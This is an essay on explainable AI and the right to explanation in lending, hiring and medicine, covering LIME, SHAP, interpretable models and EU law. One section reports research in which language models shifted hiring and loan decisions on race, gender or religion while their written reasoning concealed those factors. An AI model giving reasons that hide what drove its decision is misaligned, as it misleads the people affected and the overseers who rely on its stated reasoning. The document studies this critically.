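Kim and Routledge begin with informed consent. Someone who applies for a credit card online agrees to let the company process their data, but the agreement means little unless they know what they are agreeing to. A company that uses machine learning cannot fully explain this in advance, because its system may come to use the data in ways nobody foresaw. The applicant therefore has to trust the company to behave properly when something unexpected happens, which is reasonable only if they have evidence that the company will answer for what it does. Kim and Routledge argue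 that a company gives this evidence by being ready to explain itself afterwards, and conclude that people have a right to such explanations.

They divide this into two rights. People whom a system has harmed or wronged have a right to a remedial explanation of what happened and why. The example is David and Jamie Hansson, a married couple who applied for the Apple Card in 2019. His credit limit was 20 times hers, although they filed joint tax returns and her credit score was higher. Customer service blamed the algorithm. On this argument, the company should tell her which features led to her limit, not just give a general assurance that the algorithm ignores gender.

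Kim and Routledge argue that compensation without an explanation is not enough, because people often cannot tell what needs correcting, or who should correct it, until they know what went wrong. They add that a genuine apology includes an explanation.

The second right is the right to an updating explanation, which people can request even if nothing has gone wrong. Trust should change with the evidence, so people who agreed last year to share their data with a company need to know how the company has used it since.

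Kim and Routledge accept that a right to explanation loses much of its basis when a decision-maker does not need consent, and the stakes may be highest in these cases. A court does not need a defendant's consent to sentence them, so the argument does little to support a right to explanation for someone like Loomis. Job applicants are in between, since they may have to accept a platform's terms if every employer in their field uses it.

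### Whether reliability is enough

A critic could object that people do not need explanations to trust something reliable. Patients reasonably take medicines that nobody fully understands if trials show they work. Similarly, if a lender published its error rates, they might give applicants better grounds for trust than an explanation that sounds convincing even when the score is wrong.

Kim and Routledge's account of trust suggests a reply to this objection, though they do not discuss it in these terms. To trust someone is to expect them to be both competent and committed to treating you properly. A good record of predictions is evidence of competence, but it does not show whether the lender will correct a mistake in an applicant's file or use the data for something else. Even if a score is right for 95 per cent of applicants, the other 5 per cent depend on how the lender handles the error.

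The objection is more convincing for staff. A loan officer mainly needs to know when a score is likely to be wrong, and in Bansal and colleagues' experiments, the AI's stated confidence was as useful for this as an explanation. For people subject to the decisions, the reply shows that reliability is not enough, but it doesn't show that the missing evidence has to be an explanation. An independent appeals process or a public record of corrected mistakes could also show that a lender is committed to treating people properly. Kim and Routledge call the readiness to explain "unique" in their premise, but later allow that it may not be the only suitable evidence. A lender's readiness to explain itself also shows little commitment if nobody can check whether its explanations are true.

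## Whether explanations reveal errors in a system

Before anyone uses a scoring system, developers usually check it for errors by testing it on past cases they kept out of its training and counting how often it is right. A model can pass this test and still rely on a pattern that breaks down once people start acting on its scores. Explanations might show developers and auditors such a pattern in time, which is why validation is the third aim on Kasirzadeh's 2019 list.

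### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how American researchers in the mid-1990s compared models that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could have used the predictions to admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset, when each patient who died was paired with each patient who survived, a neural network gave the patient who died the higher risk in 86 per cent of pairs, compared with 77 per cent for logistic regression. Guessing would score 50 per cent on this measure, which is called the AUC.

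Another model in the study consisted of rules that people could read. One rule was that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than others. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment there lowered their death rate. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied patients with asthma the treatment that kept them alive.

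Testing the models on more of the same records could not have exposed the problem, because the asthma patients in those records had also received intensive care. A model that predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma would therefore have scored better than one that predicted a higher risk.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same asthma pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, but worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received prompt treatment that made them look low-risk. They therefore chose logistic regression. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could fix that by changing one weight.

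Caruana and colleagues later analysed records of 14,199 of these patients with a newer kind of model, which shows the effect of each feature as a separate curve and the effects of a few pairs of features as charts. Its AUC was 0.858, slightly higher than that of the other models they tried, including logistic regression at 0.843. The curves showed the asthma pattern again, and showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect that patients with these conditions also received earlier or more intensive care. The curves cannot confirm this, but doctors can use them to decide what to investigate.

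A lender could make the same kind of mistake. Suppose it used to require a guarantor from anyone with less than a year in their job. Most of those loans would have been safe, so a model trained on them might treat a short time in the job as a good sign. If the lender then relied on the scores and stopped asking for guarantors, it would discover the error only when borrowers stopped paying.

### Whether accuracy is enough

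Some philosophers think that we should judge a system by its accuracy, whether or not anyone can explain it. Buijsman (2026) sets out their arguments before opposing them in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*. Alex London compares unexplained systems to medicines that work for unknown reasons, and argues that a less accurate system harms patients whose illness it misses. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma argue that doctors are justified in trusting a reliable system even if nobody can see how it works. Maya Krishnan adds that developers can detect and correct discrimination from the pattern of outcomes, as ProPublica tried to do with COMPAS.

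The asthma rule looks like a counterexample, but defenders of this view can reply that the researchers measured the wrong kind of accuracy. A hospital needs to know how well a model predicts deaths among patients it might send home, and a clinical trial could measure that. But such a trial would have put patients with asthma at risk, and might have revealed the error only after some had died.

Durán and Jongsma have a better reply, because they require a reliable system not only to do well in tests but also to produce outputs that make sense in light of expert knowledge. On this view, a system that predicts criminality from photographs of faces is unreliable however well it does in tests, because experts know that faces are not a sound basis for the prediction. But experts could apply the same check to the pneumonia network only if they knew what it had learned about asthma. Explanations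 would then be one way to find out whether a system is reliable.

Buijsman's main reply is that in high-stakes settings a person usually has the final say on each decision, and needs to know when to doubt a particular output. Someone who knows only that a system is 86 per cent accurate overall cannot tell which 14 outputs in 100 are wrong. Buijsman cites an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with the help of an AI that was right 86 per cent of the time. They were right 53.9 per cent of the time with its advice and 55.5 per cent without it, because they usually kept their own answer when the AI disagreed. In another experiment, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates. Those helped by an AI that was right 85 per cent of the time did worse and put in less effort than those whose AI was right 75 per cent of the time.

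These results show that an accurate system does not guarantee accurate decisions, but not that explanations would have helped. The experiments on appropriate reliance give little reason to expect that they would. Buijsman accepts that current explanations usually fall short, and suggests giving opaque systems a smaller role, so that people can explain their final decisions without referring to the AI. For example, a loan officer might use the software to flag applications for a second look, then decide them on grounds the officer can state.

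### How LIME and Shapley values work

Developers who already have a complex model often look for errors with feature attributions. LIME, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, explains one output at a time by fitting a simple model to the complex one:

1. It makes many altered copies of an applicant's record, for instance with a higher income or less time in the job.
2. It runs the complex model on each copy.
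3. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the more closely the copy resembles the real applicant.
4. It fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum of the features, to the complex model's outputs. Copies with larger weights count for more.
5. It reports the weights in the sum as the explanation.

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, write this out as a formula. In slightly simplified notation, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimizes

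Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

where f is the complex model, z is an altered copy, π(z) is the weight of that copy, and Ω(g) is a penalty for making the simple model too complicated. Babic and Cohen point out that mathematics does not determine how to measure closeness, how large the penalty should be or what type of simple model to use. Whoever runs LIME has to choose.

The Shapley value comes from game theory. Lloyd Shapley devised it in the early 1950s to divide what a group of players earns together according to what each one contributes. SHAP applies it to models by treating the features as players and the output as their earnings. If there are n features, the share of feature i is

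φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of features that leaves out i, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of features in S. v(S) is the score when the features in S have the applicant's values and all the others have a comparison applicant's values. The second bracket is therefore the change in the score when feature i also takes the applicant's value. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the features in which those in S, and no others, come before i.

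The imaginary lender adds ten points for applicants who both earn more than 40,000 euros and have spent more than two years in the job. One applicant earns 45,000 euros and has been in the job for three years, while the comparison applicant earns 30,000 euros and has been in the job for one year. Both have a debt ratio of 40, so they differ only in income and time in the job.

| Features with the applicant's values | Score |
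|---|---|
| Neither | 60 − 40 + 6 = 26 |
| Income only | 90 − 40 + 6 = 56 |
| Months in the job only | 60 − 40 + 18 = 38 |
| Both | 90 − 40 + 18 + 10 = 78 |

With two features there are two possible orders, so each counts for half:

income = ½ × (56 − 26) + ½ × (78 − 38) = 35

months in the job = ½ × (38 − 26) + ½ × (78 − 56) = 17

The shares add up to 52, the difference between the two applicants' scores. But an auditor who sees only 35 and 17 cannot tell that the lender has a bonus, because a lender with no bonus would produce the same two numbers if it gave about 2.33 points per thousand euros and 0.71 points per month. The two lenders would score other applicants differently. If the applicant had only 24 months in the job, the score would fall by 8.5 points at the lender with no bonus, but by 16 at the lender with one.

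LIME can also miss the bonus. If every altered copy still has an income above 40,000 euros and more than 24 months in the job, all of them get the ten points, and LIME finds only the ordinary weights of 2 and 0.5. If the copies vary more widely, some lose the bonus and both weights come out larger.

Exact Shapley values require a score for every combination of features. Two features have four combinations, but 20 features have more than a million, so SHAP software often estimates the values from a sample. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) warns that a lender running such an estimate twice on the same application can get two different sets of important features.

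### When explanation methods disagree

Different methods can also give different explanations of the same output. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American companies. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method to explain an output, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen two explanations of a loan refusal, one in which a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal and one in which it counted against it.

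Krishna and colleagues then compared six explanation methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP. They used COMPAS records of 4,937 defendants, with seven features each, and records of 1,000 German loan applicants, with 20 each. When they explained a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings for some defendants, so features that one method ranked high tended to rank low in the other. The methods disagreed more on the German loans, perhaps because there were more features to rank. They also disagreed at least as much on neural networks as on logistic regression.

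Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they measure different things. Some methods report how much the output changes when a feature changes slightly. In the imaginary lender's original formula, these amounts are the weights, so time in the job comes last, at 0.5 points a month. Others compare the applicant with an average one. Time in the job came first for the refused applicant when the average applicant had spent 48 months in the job. The ranking by weights also depends on the units. If the lender recorded years instead of months, the weight would be 6 and time in the job would come first, although the lender would make the same decisions.

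Anyone who uses attributions to look for errors needs to know what each method measures. Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to 25 people from universities and companies, most of whom had used such methods, and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of responses, people either chose by an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

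A company can also exploit the choice of explanation. Martens and colleagues give the example of a lender that tells a woman she would have got a loan with a higher income, more time in her job and a smaller loan, but not that she would also have got it if she had been a man. The explanation she gets may be true, but an auditor would need the one the lender left out.

*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) compares how well different explanation methods suit the European Union's main law on AI. For high-risk systems, Article 11 requires technical documentation, Articles 13 and 14 cover instructions and human oversight, and Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation. The researchers rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on properties such as faithfulness, stability and simplicity,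 then combined the ratings into a score between 0 and 1 for each set of requirements.

SHAP ranked first every time, with scores from 0.76 to 0.84. LIME's ratings, none above 3, gave it a score of 0.40 for Article 86, and the researchers ruled it out for Article 11 because it explains only individual outputs. They gave SHAP the top rating for identifying the right features, but noted that this rating applies to exact values and that estimates can be less faithful.

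These scores summarize expert judgement, and Sovrano and colleagues warn that a high score does not prove that a method complies with the law. They began with ratings from ChatGPT and revised them all after reviewing published research. Averaging can also hide a serious weakness. A method called Anchors explains an output with a short if-then rule, but someone who asked twice about the same decision might get two different rules. Anchors received the lowest possible rating for stability, which the researchers consider mandatory under Article 86, yet it still came second for that article.

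### Using a model that people can read

Rudin would avoid these problems by using a model that needs no separate explanation. One example predicts whether a defendant will be arrested within two years:

1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
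4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Rudin reports that this list is as accurate as COMPAS on the data from Broward County, with similar rates of both kinds of error. COMPAS was right about 65 per cent of the time on that data, so the list is probably wrong for about one defendant in three. But anyone can see how the list works and object, for example, that it predicts an arrest for a 20-year-old man with a clean record but not for a 30-year-old with three earlier offences. A judge can also see that the list ignores how serious the current crime is. COMPAS ignores it too, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this.

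A program called CORELS produced the list. It looks for the list of rules with the lowest value of

share of people misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list would take far too long, but CORELS can prove that most of them don't need checking. It found the best list for Broward County in less than a minute.

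Rudin argues that readable models can be more accurate, because developers who see what a model has learned can correct the data and try again. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1 per cent, but interpreting the results and reprocessing the data improved the predictions significantly.

Rudin proposes banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker proposal is to make companies report how accurate an interpretable model would be. Courts and employers could then see how much accuracy they would gain by accepting an opaque system.

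The results from Caruana and colleagues support Rudin's view of tabular data with meaningful features. They tested their readable model on the pneumonia records and on a much larger dataset about patients who return to hospital within 30 days. On the larger dataset, the readable model had an AUC of 0.783, and the best opaque model had 0.784. But readable models still take effort to read. The pneumonia model has 56 curves and charts, so an expert could check it but a patient probably could not.

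Rudin's argument is harder to apply to images and free text, including CVs. She accepts that deep learning is much better than other methods at analysing images, and that interpretability is harder to define for images. But she expects that developers can make such models partly interpretable without losing accuracy.

### Explanations that fit the decision but not its cause

Babic and Cohen think interpretable models are sometimes less accurate, but they would rather lose some accuracy than rely on post-hoc explanations, which they call "insincere-by-design". They compare methods such as LIME and SHAP to a court clerk who has to explain why a judge refused someone parole. The clerk notices that everyone who got parole that morning had earned a high school equivalency diploma in prison and that this prisoner had not, and gives this as the reason. This reason fits the morning's decisions, but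 the judge may have had others. If everyone who got parole had worn a blue T-shirt, that would have fitted just as well. Babic and Cohen argue that explanation methods cannot tell these two patterns apart. Campaigners who believed the clerk might waste time fighting a rule that the judge does not use.

Their other example is an imaginary law school that uses a neural network to choose students by their grades and test scores. The boundary between acceptance and rejection is a curve, and the school explains each rejection with a straight line that approximates the curve near that applicant. Two rejected applicants can receive different lines, and each would have been admitted under the other's line. If they compared their explanations, they would conclude that the school had misled at least one of them.

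The comparison with the clerk understates what LIME can do, because LIME runs the model on new cases, while the clerk can only look at decisions the judge has already made. If a model ignores T-shirts, changing their colour doesn't change its output, so LIME gives them a weight close to zero. The clerk is more like a simple model fitted only to past decisions, such as the address rule that reproduces most refusals by a lender that never looks at addresses. Some versions of SHAP have a similar weakness. They fill in missing features with values that usually occur with the known ones, so they can assign importance to a feature the model ignores if it is correlated with one the model uses.

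The law school's two lines are consistent if the school makes clear that each applies only near one applicant, since a curve has different slopes in different places. But an auditor who wants to know how the whole system behaves could easily mistake one of them for the school's general rule after reading a few individual explanations.

Babic and Cohen also discuss the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield's argument that a lender can give any legitimate reason that fits the case, such as a low credit score, even if the algorithm refused the loan for a different reason. Such a reason might justify the decision, but it would not help anyone find errors, because a lender whose model relied on race could often cite a low credit score instead.

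### Language models that state their own reasons

Employers can now ask a language model to read a CV, write out its reasoning and then decide whether to invite the candidate to an interview. This written reasoning, called a chain of thought, is not guaranteed to mention everything that influenced the decision. It may still seem more trustworthy than an explanation from a separate method, because it comes from the same model as the decision.

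In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested language models in simulated hiring, using real CVs and changing only the details that signalled a candidate's race or gender, such as the name. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. In simple tests the models treated the groups almost equally. But when the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name and a description of its culture, or told the models to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates, differences in interview rates reached 12 percentage points. The models favoured black candidates over white ones and women over men.

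The researchers searched the stated reasons for keywords and had another language model review them, but found no mention of race or gender as a factor. They then examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet, a model trained to reason before answering, changed its decision when only the demographic signal changed. Its reasoning did not mention race or gender in any of these cases. The instructions not to discriminate may have made such mentions less likely, but many employers would probably include similar instructions.

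Karvonen and Marks had more success when they changed the models' internal activity. In models whose internals they could access, they measured how the average activity differed between texts about different groups, then removed this difference while the models assessed candidates. The gaps in interview rates between groups usually fell below 1 percentage point, and always below 2.5. An employer that uses a commercial model through a website cannot do this.

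A later study, *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026), searched for hidden factors without specifying them in advance. A language model read sample applications and suggested factors that might influence a decision. For each factor, software then created pairs of applications meant to differ only in that factor. The researchers counted a factor as hidden if it shifted decisions significantly but the tested model cited it in no more than 30 per cent of the cases where its decision changed. They tested seven models on three kinds of decision.

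| Decision | Hidden factors that improved an applicant's chances | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Job interview | Being a woman | 5 of 7 |
| | A name or affiliation associated with black people | 5 of 7 |
| | Speaking Spanish, which the job did not require | 1 of 7 |
| Loan | Being a woman | 5 of 7 |
| | Good English | 3 of 7 |
| | Writing formally | 2 of 7 |
| | Belonging to an ethnic minority | 2 of 7 |
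| | Belonging to a minority religion | 1 of 7 |
| University place | Belonging to an ethnic minority | 4 of 7 |
| | Being a woman | 3 of 7 |

Most of these factors changed acceptance rates by 2 to 6 percentage points. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans for applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the cases where its decision changed. In two applications with identical finances, it described the debts as an insurmountable problem in one and as outweighed by other strengths in the other.

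The models disclosed many other influences, including whether a candidate lived near the job or had international experience. Grok 4.1 Fast disclosed the most, mentioning one factor related to race in 67.5 per cent of its ordinary responses, compared with 6 per cent for GPT-4.1. But it often mentioned an applicant's background only to call it irrelevant. Arcuschin and colleagues counted that as disclosure, although a model can still be influenced by a factor it dismisses.

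Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean any systematic shift in decisions, and leave open whether each shift is unfair. They also warn that some pairs of applications may have differed in unintended ways. All seven models date from 2025, and newer ones may reveal more or less.

In other experiments, researchers plant a hint in a question and check whether the model's explanation mentions using it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes one such study in which the explanations of models trained to reason did so less than 20 per cent of the time. It adds that these models are still more faithful than models without this training. In loan decisions, however, Arcuschin and colleagues found as many hidden factors in a reasoning model as in a similar model without the training.

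Researchers also test whether a model's answer depends on its stated reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments that cut the reasoning short or insert mistakes into it. If the answer stays the same, the reasoning probably did not produce it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets out three conditions for faithful reasoning. The reasoning must be sufficient, meaning that it determines the answer; complete, meaning that it captures everything in the prompt that affected the answer; and necessary, meaning that altering it changes the answer.

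The loan decisions suggest that reasoning could meet these conditions and still mislead a reader. The applicant's religion may have changed how Claude Sonnet 4 described the debts, and that description may have led to the decision. If so, religion influenced the decision through the written reasoning, but nobody could have learned this by reading it. *Lie to Me* therefore distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, which is how well people can use the reasoning to detect what influenced a model.

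In both hiring studies, researchers found the hidden factors by changing one detail and repeating the decision. An employer can do the same with its own software, even if it cannot see how the software works. But someone, or another language model, has to think of the right detail to change. The pneumonia researchers did not need to suspect asthma in advance, because they could read the rule.

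## Accountability and the right to an explanation in European law

A developer who finds an error in a scoring system can often decide alone whether to correct it and whether to tell anyone. Accountability, the fourth aim on Kasirzadeh's 2019 list, would take that choice away. Several European Union laws now require decision-makers to explain automated decisions, and the EU's highest court has begun to settle what those explanations must include.

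### What an explanation adds to accountability

Accountability is a relation between a decision-maker and someone it must answer to. In a widely used definition by the Dutch scholar Mark Bovens, the decision-maker must explain and justify its conduct, the other party can ask questions and pass judgement, and the decision-maker may face consequences. When a lender refuses a loan, the other party might be the applicant, a regulator or a court.

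An explanation provides only part of the first step of accountability, because explaining how a score was produced does not justify using it. Glenn Rodríguez could point to the wrong answer on his COMPAS form but could not make the parole board change its decision. In the Loomis case, the Wisconsin court had the power to ask questions and overturn the sentence, but neither side could tell it how COMPAS worked.

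Decision-makers have a motive to explain their decisions in a flattering way, since a damaging explanation could lead to a lawsuit or a fine. Someone therefore has to be able to check the explanation.

### The dispute over what the GDPR promised

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has applied since May 2018, but its rule on automated decisions is much older. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the rule to a French law of 1978, under which courts could not assess people's behaviour by automated processing alone. A 1995 EU directive extended the idea beyond courts.

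Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The automatic refusal of an online credit application is a standard example. Companies may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorizes it, or if the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

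That list does not include explanation. A right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" appears only in Recital 71, which is part of the preamble. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital cannot create a right by itself. Article 15, on access to personal data, is binding but vaguer. It lets anyone subject to such a decision ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the consequences for them. Articles 13 and 14 require companies to provide the same information even if no one asks.

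In 2017 Wachter, Mittelstadt and the philosopher Luciano Floridi argued that none of this amounted to a right to an explanation of a particular decision. On their reading, a company had to describe how its system worked in general, which it could do before deciding about anyone. The legal scholars Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information is meaningful only if it helps people to use their rights, including the right to contest a decision. The imaginary lender could satisfy the first reading by telling everyone that it considers income, debts and time in the job, but under the second it would have to tell the refused applicant enough to see what to challenge.

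*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) reports that many scholars doubted a right to an explanation would achieve much even if it existed, because many types of automated decisions fall outside the GDPR's rules. If a loan officer considers the score and then decides, the decision is not "solely" automated. European regulators warned in 2017 that the human involvement must be more than token. The officer needs both the training and the authority to depart from the score, according to *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025), a legal opinion published by Austria's social affairs ministry. But on a common view, Article 22 did not apply when an officer looked at each case and still deferred too readily to the software.

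### Who has to explain a credit score

Many German lenders buy credit scores from an agency called SCHUFA. A loan applicant whom a lender had refused asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in outline but kept the weights secret, and argued that it only supplied information while its customers made the decisions. The lender could not have explained the score either, because SCHUFA had calculated it.

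The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled on 7 December 2023 that an agency that calculates a credit score is itself making an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The agency must then give the person an explanation.

Recruitment has a similar gap when the vendor calculates the score but holds the employer responsible for the decision, as Talenteria does. A European court might extend the SCHUFA reasoning to a vendor whose scores employers follow closely, though the case concerned only credit. Applicants would still have to show that the employer or lender drew strongly on the score, usually without knowing how it made its decision.

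### The refusal of a ten-euro phone contract

The next case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract that would have cost 10 euros a month. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had assessed her automatically and found her not creditworthy enough. CK, as the court papers call her, complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved in the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that it had told her enough and that the rest was a trade secret.

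The agency lost in October 2019. It had told CK a score and said that it had given "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data about her. Even if her age, address and sex all counted equally, she could not tell whether her address had helped or harmed her. The information also seemed false, because the disclosed score indicated very good credit, while the assessment behind the refusal did not.

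The agency gave CK nothing more after she won, and the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough. She went to court again. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who concluded that the agency had to disclose at least:

- the personal data it had used about her
- the formula
- the value it had given her for each factor
- the ranges within which different people receive the same value for a factor.

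So that CK could check whether this information was true, the expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR required.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice found that Article 15 of the GDPR contains "a genuine right to an explanation", covering both how the automated process works and its result for the person. Its main reason, similar to Selbst and Powles's argument, was that people cannot make full use of their right to contest a decision unless they understand the reasons for it. The judges also compared translations of the word "meaningful" in the GDPR, which suggest usefulness in Dutch, relevance in Romanian and importance in Spanish, and treated these meanings as complementary.

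A company must therefore explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and easily understood form. The person must be able to understand which of their data the system used and, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how it used them. A company cannot use the complexity of its system as an excuse. If Dun & Bradstreet told CK one result and based its real assessment on another, it must explain the difference.

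Handing over the algorithm does not fulfil this duty. The court reasoned that neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. Most people could not use the weights of a neural network to find out why a lender refused them. The imaginary lender's formula, however, has only three terms, so disclosing it with the applicant's own figures might be acceptable.

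The court suggested that a company could instead give a counterfactual explanation, telling people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. But it left the Vienna court to decide whether this would be enough, and such an explanation is hard to reconcile with its other requirements. An applicant told only that a lower debt ratio would have been enough does not learn that the lender also used how long they had been in their job.

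The words "actually applied" could cause more difficulty for lenders with complex models. An explanation from LIME, for example, describes a simplified stand-in for the lender's model. The court's wording implies that a plausible account is not enough if the system worked differently, though the court did not discuss explanation methods.

### How courts weigh trade secrets

Under EU law, information is a trade secret if it is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder takes reasonable steps to protect it. A scoring formula can easily qualify. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data when access would compromise a trade secret, whether the secret belonged to the company holding the data or to someone else.

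The Court of Justice ruled that Austria could not apply this exclusion. The GDPR requires someone to weigh the person's right of access against the company's interest in secrecy in each case, so a country cannot decide the result in advance. The GDPR's preamble protects trade secrets but adds that companies should not use them to refuse people all information.

A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must now give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court weighs both sides' interests and decides how much of it, if any, the person may see. The same applies if the explanation would reveal other people's data, as the expert's list of scores might.

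Under the Austrian ruling, a company no longer decides alone what its trade secret covers. Northpointe, by contrast, kept the COMPAS formula from both Loomis and the judges. The comparison is limited because a separate EU directive, not the GDPR, covers personal data in criminal cases.

Under this arrangement, the judge may see the formula while the applicant sees a short explanation, and the applicant has to trust the judge to confirm that the two match. The Vienna court had asked whether CK herself must be able to verify the explanation. The Court of Justice confirmed that she may check her own data, but it did not give her a general right to everything she would need to check the calculation. Judges may also need help checking the calculation, as the Vienna court did.

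More than five years passed between CK's first victory in court and the ruling from the Court of Justice. Others may now get answers faster. According to Rijo, an Austrian court applied the ruling in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to provide the required information.

### New rights for borrowers and for people scored by high-risk AI

Borrowers have had a more specific right since 20 November 2026, when the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive began to apply through national laws. Under Article 18(8), if a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess someone's creditworthiness, that person can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision (Górski, 2026, *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*). They can also ask the lender to review the decision, which American lenders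 don't have to do when they send a refusal notice.

The directive also limits lenders to relevant and accurate information about a person's income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. If an explanation showed that a lender had marked a European borrower down for shopping at pawn shops, as CompuCredit allegedly did to customers in the United States, the borrower could argue that the lender should not have used this information at all.

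Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, covers decisions that an organization bases on the output of a high-risk system, such as one that scores job applicants, borrowers or people claiming public benefits. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

| | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | AI Act, Article 86 |
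|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Significant decisions made solely by automated means, including scores that others draw strongly on | Credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data | Significant decisions that rely on a listed high-risk system |
| Who must explain | The company responsible for processing the data | The lender | The organization that uses the system |
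| What it must explain | The procedure and principles actually applied | The assessment, with the logic, risks and effects of the processing | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |
| Start date | 25 May 2018 | 20 November 2026 | 2 August 2026, but see below |

Wendehorst and Dorffner report that the European Parliament added Article 86 in June 2023, and that neither the European Commission's draft nor the member states' joint position had contained anything like it. Its supporters wanted it to cover decisions in which a human takes part, which Article 22 of the GDPR mostly did not. The SCHUFA judgment then widened Article 22 and made the new right less necessary. Wendehorst and Dorffner argue that Article 86 must still be broader, and should cover any use of a system that can substantially influence the decision.

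The AI Act exempts some systems from its high-risk rules, for example if they only do preparatory work for an assessment. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, warns that companies could use these exemptions to avoid explaining their systems. A vendor might describe software that ranks CVs as preparation for a recruiter's decision. Wendehorst and Dorffner accept that Article 86 does not apply if the vendor's system is genuinely exempt. But they argue that an employer using a high-risk system cannot avoid the article by claiming that it used the system only in a minor way.

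Article 86 also applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the same right. Górski concludes that it does not apply to credit scoring, because Article 18(8) already provides that right. But a borrower could argue that Article 18(8) does not cover the role the AI played, and that Article 86 still entitles them to learn it. Job applicants have no equivalent of the credit directive, so Article 86 could add more to their rights.

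### Whether the EU postponed Article 86

In summer 2026 the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation, postponed much of the EU's AI Act. Most of the rules for high-risk systems in hiring, credit and similar areas will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. The regulation neither changes nor delays Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. Article 86 therefore began to apply on 2 August 2026, when the rest of the Act became generally applicable, a date the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms.

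It is unclear whether anyone can use the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act yet. The article applies only to high-risk systems, but the EU has postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. An employer could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027. A rejected applicant could reply that Article 86 refers to an annex that lists recruitment software by name, and that lawmakers would have postponed Article 86 too if they had wanted to.

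The amending regulation also revised another provision that helps employers. If a high-risk system is already on the market when the postponed rules take effect, the AI Act will bind the companies that supply or use it only if its design changes significantly after that. Read literally, this exempts employers from Article 86 for every recruitment system now in use, and some of those systems will remain exempt even after 2027. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

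### Fines and workplace rules

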